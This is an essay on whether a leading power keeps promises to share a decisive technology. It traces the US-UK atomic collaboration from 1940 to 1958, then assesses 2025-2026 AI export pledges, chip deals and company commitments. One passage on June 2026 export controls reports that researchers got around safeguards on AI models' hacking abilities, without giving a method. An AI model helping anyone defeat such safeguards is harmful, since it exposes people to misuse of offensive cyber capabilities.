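In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235. By July 1941 a British government committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in two years. Britain passed these findings to the United States, whose own project was behind. In October 1941 President Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. The British hesitated, partly because they doubted American security, and the projects stayed separate.

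Within a year the Americans were ahead. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that the country's early research was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade on it quickly. But the heads of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had already decided that they no longer needed British help, and in December Roosevelt limited the exchange to what Britain could use during the war. When Britain retaliated by sending no more scientists, the Americans stopped sharing altogether.

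British officials then estimated that building a bomb alone would take 20,000 workers and up to five years, and decided to approach the Americans again first. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had also changed their minds, because they thought a few British physicists could speed up parts of the work.

### Two promises that few people knew about

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. Each country promised not to use atomic bombs against the other. Each also promised not to use them against anyone else, or pass on information about them, without the other's consent. Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later set out the other terms in an internal history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information fully. A joint committee would decide case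 by case whether to approve exchanges on the design and operation of large plants. The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain got after the war.

The agreement was therefore weakest on how to build and run the plants, the knowledge Britain would need most in peacetime. It also dealt mainly with winning the war. In September 1944, the two leaders signed a second document at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. It promised that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement." On paper, the United States could not stop sharing without British consent, even once it had the bomb and no longer needed Britain's help.

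Both documents were secret, and the Hyde Park text rejected the idea of telling the world about the project, as Nuclear Museum's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* records. Only two of Roosevelt's advisers knew about the Hyde Park promise, and one of them remembered it poorly. When British officials raised it in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy. Someone had apparently filed it among naval papers, not knowing that "Tube Alloys" was the code name for the atomic project. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until May 1947, although a Soviet spy had reported its details to Moscow 16 days after the signing.

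### How the exchange ended

By August 1945 both signatories had left office. Roosevelt had died in April, and Churchill had lost an election in July. In November their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a short statement with Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. A longer memorandum, which officials signed at the same time, applied those words only to basic scientific research.

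The difference mattered as soon as Britain decided to build its own large reactors. American officials objected that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, and that the publicity might upset talks on international control of the bomb. They also worried about plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. In the telegrams that followed, as Arneson summarises them, Attlee complained that Britain had given up its own work during the war, and that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, which benefited them, but not in areas that would benefit Britain. Truman held that nobody had told him "full and effective cooperation" included plant designs, and that he had not signed on that understanding.

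Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it. According to the historian Andrew Brown, the bill at first allowed for some exchange with other countries. Under the version Truman signed in August 1946, anyone who passed on "restricted data", a category that included civilian information, could face the death penalty. When the law took effect in January 1947, British scientists still in the United States could no longer read papers they had written days earlier. Churchill told Parliament in 1954 that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement in January 1952, more than five years after the Act passed (Hansard (1954)).

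### Why the promise did not hold

Secrecy is the simplest explanation. Congress might have written an exception for Britain if it had known of the promises, and Britain could not easily appeal to the public. As late as 1951, Truman refused Churchill's request to publish the Quebec Agreement, so the United States controlled whether its own voters learned of the promise it had made.

But a larger audience might not have helped. When the congressional committee on atomic energy finally heard about the Quebec Agreement, its members were furious that Britain had a say over the use of American bombs and pressed Truman to remove the clause. In a poll in September 1949, 72 per cent of Americans agreed that the United States should not share its atomic secrets with England. Publicity would probably have increased the political risk of making the promise more than the risk of breaking it. This fits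 Snyder and Borghard's finding that voters care more about the policy than about whether it matches an earlier commitment.

Spy scandals also played a part. A Soviet cipher clerk, Igor Gouzenko, defected in Ottawa in September 1945, and his evidence led to the conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal. Sharing secrets with Britain then became very hard to defend in Washington. But the Americans had already cut back the exchange in 1942, and they resumed it in 1958 although a far more damaging British spy, Klaus Fuchs, had been exposed in 1950. The scandals help explain the law's strictness and timing, but not why American officials were reluctant in the first place.

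What Britain could offer at each stage is a better guide to what the Americans shared.

| Period | What Britain had that the United States wanted | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | The more advanced research | Proposed a joint effort |
| Late 1942 | Little that American officials thought they needed | Restricted the exchange, then stopped it |
| 1943 | A few physicists who could speed up the work | Agreed to share, with limits on plant designs |
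| 1946 | A claim to half of the new uranium ore, not yet a pressing problem | Ended technical exchange by law |
| 1948 | A stockpile of ore that American plants needed | Reopened exchange on nine topics |
| 1958 | Its own hydrogen bomb and a shared Soviet threat | Agreed to exchange nuclear information, technology and materials |

Britain behaved similarly when it was the stronger party. It had secretly agreed to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. When the United States and Canada objected in 1944, Britain broke this promise because it needed the Americans more than the French.

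The pattern supports sceptics who think promises last only while the other side has some leverage over the leading state. It is not conclusive, because changes of leadership, secrecy and loose wording also made the promises less likely to last. Nobody tried a public treaty with exact terms and an agreed penalty, so we cannot tell from this case whether one would have held.

### What the breach cost, and why sharing resumed

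Washington's main sacrifice was uranium. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the United States and Britain each got half of the new ore. Britain had no large plants running yet, so ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States decided to reopen talks, and four of its five aims concerned ore.

The result was a January 1948 arrangement known as the *modus vivendi*. The United States got most of the available ore, and Britain got information on nine agreed topics, so far as American law allowed. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's formal say over the use of the bomb. The ore had given Britain some of the leverage that comes from holding a hostage, but Britain could trade the stockpile only once. Over the following years, as Arneson acknowledged, the United States shared less than Britain wanted.

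The other consequences were milder. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which meant one more nuclear power outside American control. The grievance was still felt in December 1962, when one speaker in talks about missiles recalled that many people, including some Americans, felt that Britain had been treated harshly (National Security Archive (1962)). But the alliance survived, because Britain needed protection from the Soviet Union more than it needed to punish a broken promise. It let American bombers use its airfields in 1948 and joined NATO with the United States in 1949.

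Britain also kept what it had already learned, since the law could only stop further sharing. The scientists who came home from the wartime project knew enough to be crucial to the British bomb, although they had gaps in areas such as plutonium metallurgy.

Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, but cooperation did not return. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month later and was again years ahead. Britain carried out its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test in November 1957. Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, and that July the two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that is still in force.

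Britain's progress rebuilt its leverage by making it a more useful partner, but fear of a common enemy may have mattered at least as much in restoring the promise. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and before the end of that month President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to change the law. The successful British test came about two weeks later. A leader in AI that had outgrown every competitor would have no such enemy to fear.

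The atomic case differs from an AI bargain in other ways. Britain was never going to attack the United States over a broken promise. The American monopoly ended in 1949, and even while it lasted, it did not give the United States the power to dictate to all other countries. Britain could also catch up by itself in less than six years, which a country far behind in AI might not manage. Most of what Britain wanted was power sharing, since plutonium plants make weapons. American negotiators were more flexible about commercial uses, and considered dropping the limits on Britain's industrial use of atomic energy. This is some reason to think a leader would more readily keep a promise to share money or medicine than a promise to share its best model.

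### The American AI export programme

Since 2025, the main American offer to spread AI abroad has been a plan to sell it. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the Commerce Department launched it that October (Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). Officials said the programme was meant to support American jobs and build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values" (International Trade Administration).

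The programme started slowly, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department picked the first 33 groups of companies. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the department now uses to mean ordinary commercial AI.

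American diplomats will offer the 33 packages to foreign buyers, and the companies will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). A second phase, for single deals that cover only part of the technology range, opened to applications on 30 November. In August, the State Department started a separate programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

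The AI exports programme is very weak as a costly signal, because the buyers pay and the United States gives up only some staff time and possibly some cheap credit. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would cost the United States almost nothing on net, and a leading state would run it whether or not it intended to share benefits.

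It could still tie the government's hands slightly, because the 33 groups would lose sales if Washington cut off their customers, so they might lobby against a cutoff.

### Eighteen days without access

Events in June 2026 tested how easily Washington can withdraw access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use its Mythos and Fable models. The department was concerned that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. These details come from an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to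 Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restrictions ended on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The government had not promised these users anything, so it did not break a sharing promise, but the episode showed how easily it could break one. A letter from one cabinet member ended access without a vote in Congress. Mayer Brown calls the action unprecedented and notes that the department had told companies for years that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers, but access returned within 18 days, so we don't know whether a court would have stopped a longer ban.

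Americans also lost access to the models, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users in time. This made withdrawal politically harder, since a government that can only cut off everyone has to answer to its own citizens. But that protection is accidental, and a company could remove it by learning to check its users' nationality.

Foreign governments can respond to such surprises by relying less on the supplier. An article listed in Just Security's *export controls* archive argues that unpredictable American rules are leading India to hedge against dependence on American technology. Hedging does penalize the United States, but India can do it only while it has other suppliers.

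### Chips for Qatar and a rule for five other countries

The most concrete recent pledge is to Qatar. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, to the country through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026)). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-run data centres in Qatar. The deal sets conditions on who can enter the sites or use the chips remotely, and American officials will monitor compliance.

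Here the United States is promising permission to buy chips, so it has sunk no costs. If it withdrew permission, American chipmakers would lose the sales to Qatar, but they would lose little overall if other customers wanted the same chips. Qatar would keep the chips already delivered.

The 200,000 chips in American-run data centres look a little like the deposit that Patell and Guest suggest, in which the leader keeps valuable hardware where another state could seize it. But no contract makes the chips forfeit if Washington breaks a promise, and Qatar would take a large risk by seizing them from a country it relies on for defence. The chips could just as easily give Washington leverage over Qatar, since the American operators would have to obey an order to shut the service down.

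Only days earlier, Washington had restricted other countries' access. A rule scheduled for publication on 19 November added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)). The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. The rule took effect on publication, with another 60 days for public comment. It formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that the government had never enforced. A country that had planned around the old rule would have seen it dropped within months of a change of president.

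The same rule is meant to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. So the current American pledges leave out China, the state that would most need reassurance. To the Chinese government, deals that supply chips to friendly countries while closing off Chinese access may look more like building a bloc than sharing.

### China's plan and the New Delhi declaration

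China makes its offer mainly to developing countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, its government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for wider access to computing infrastructure, more open-source technology and help for poorer countries to build their skills. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

As announced, neither the plan nor the proposal committed China to a sum of money or a schedule, or set a penalty for stopping. An organisation could add these terms later. If China paid a large part of the organisation's budget in advance, that would be a sunk cost, and a membership treaty would give other states an agreed text to hold China to. Until then, recipients who got nothing would have few specific commitments to cite against China.

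Chinese companies have shared more tangibly by publishing the weights of many of their models. This also helps the companies win users, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do with a decisive lead.

The United States and China both signed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration endorsed spreading AI's benefits widely, but the initiatives it listed were voluntary. Dozens of governments could watch for a breach, but the text is too general for any of them to prove one. The Hyde Park promise, by contrast, was specific enough to break, but almost nobody knew about it.

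| Pledge | What the leading state has given | What withdrawal would cost it, and who would impose the cost | Does it cover a dominant leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export programme | Help with sales, while buyers pay for the technology | Exporters would lose business and could lobby; buyers could look elsewhere | No |
| American deal with Qatar | Permission to buy up to 300,000 chips | Chipmakers might lose sales; Qatar could keep or seize chips on its soil | No, and it runs only through 2028 |
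| China's 2025 plan and proposed organisation | No stated sum | Some loss of goodwill among developing countries | No |
| New Delhi declaration | Nothing specific | Criticism from other signatories, with no clear breach to cite | No |

None of these pledges offers a rival a share in return for restraint. The Commerce Department even says the Qatar deal "secures America’s status as the world’s leading SI power" (U.S. Department of Commerce). The Hyde Park document was at least meant to bind the stronger party after it had won.

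### Promises by companies

AI companies could also make promises. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of world output. Courts could enforce such a contract, which makes it firmer than a press release, but only if the company could not rewrite it and the state let the courts act. OpenAI's history shows that a company can rewrite its promise. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about a quarter. Two state attorneys general reviewed the change and won some conditions, but foreign recipients had no vote. A government can also overrule a company that wants to keep sharing,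 as one did with Anthropic in June 2026.
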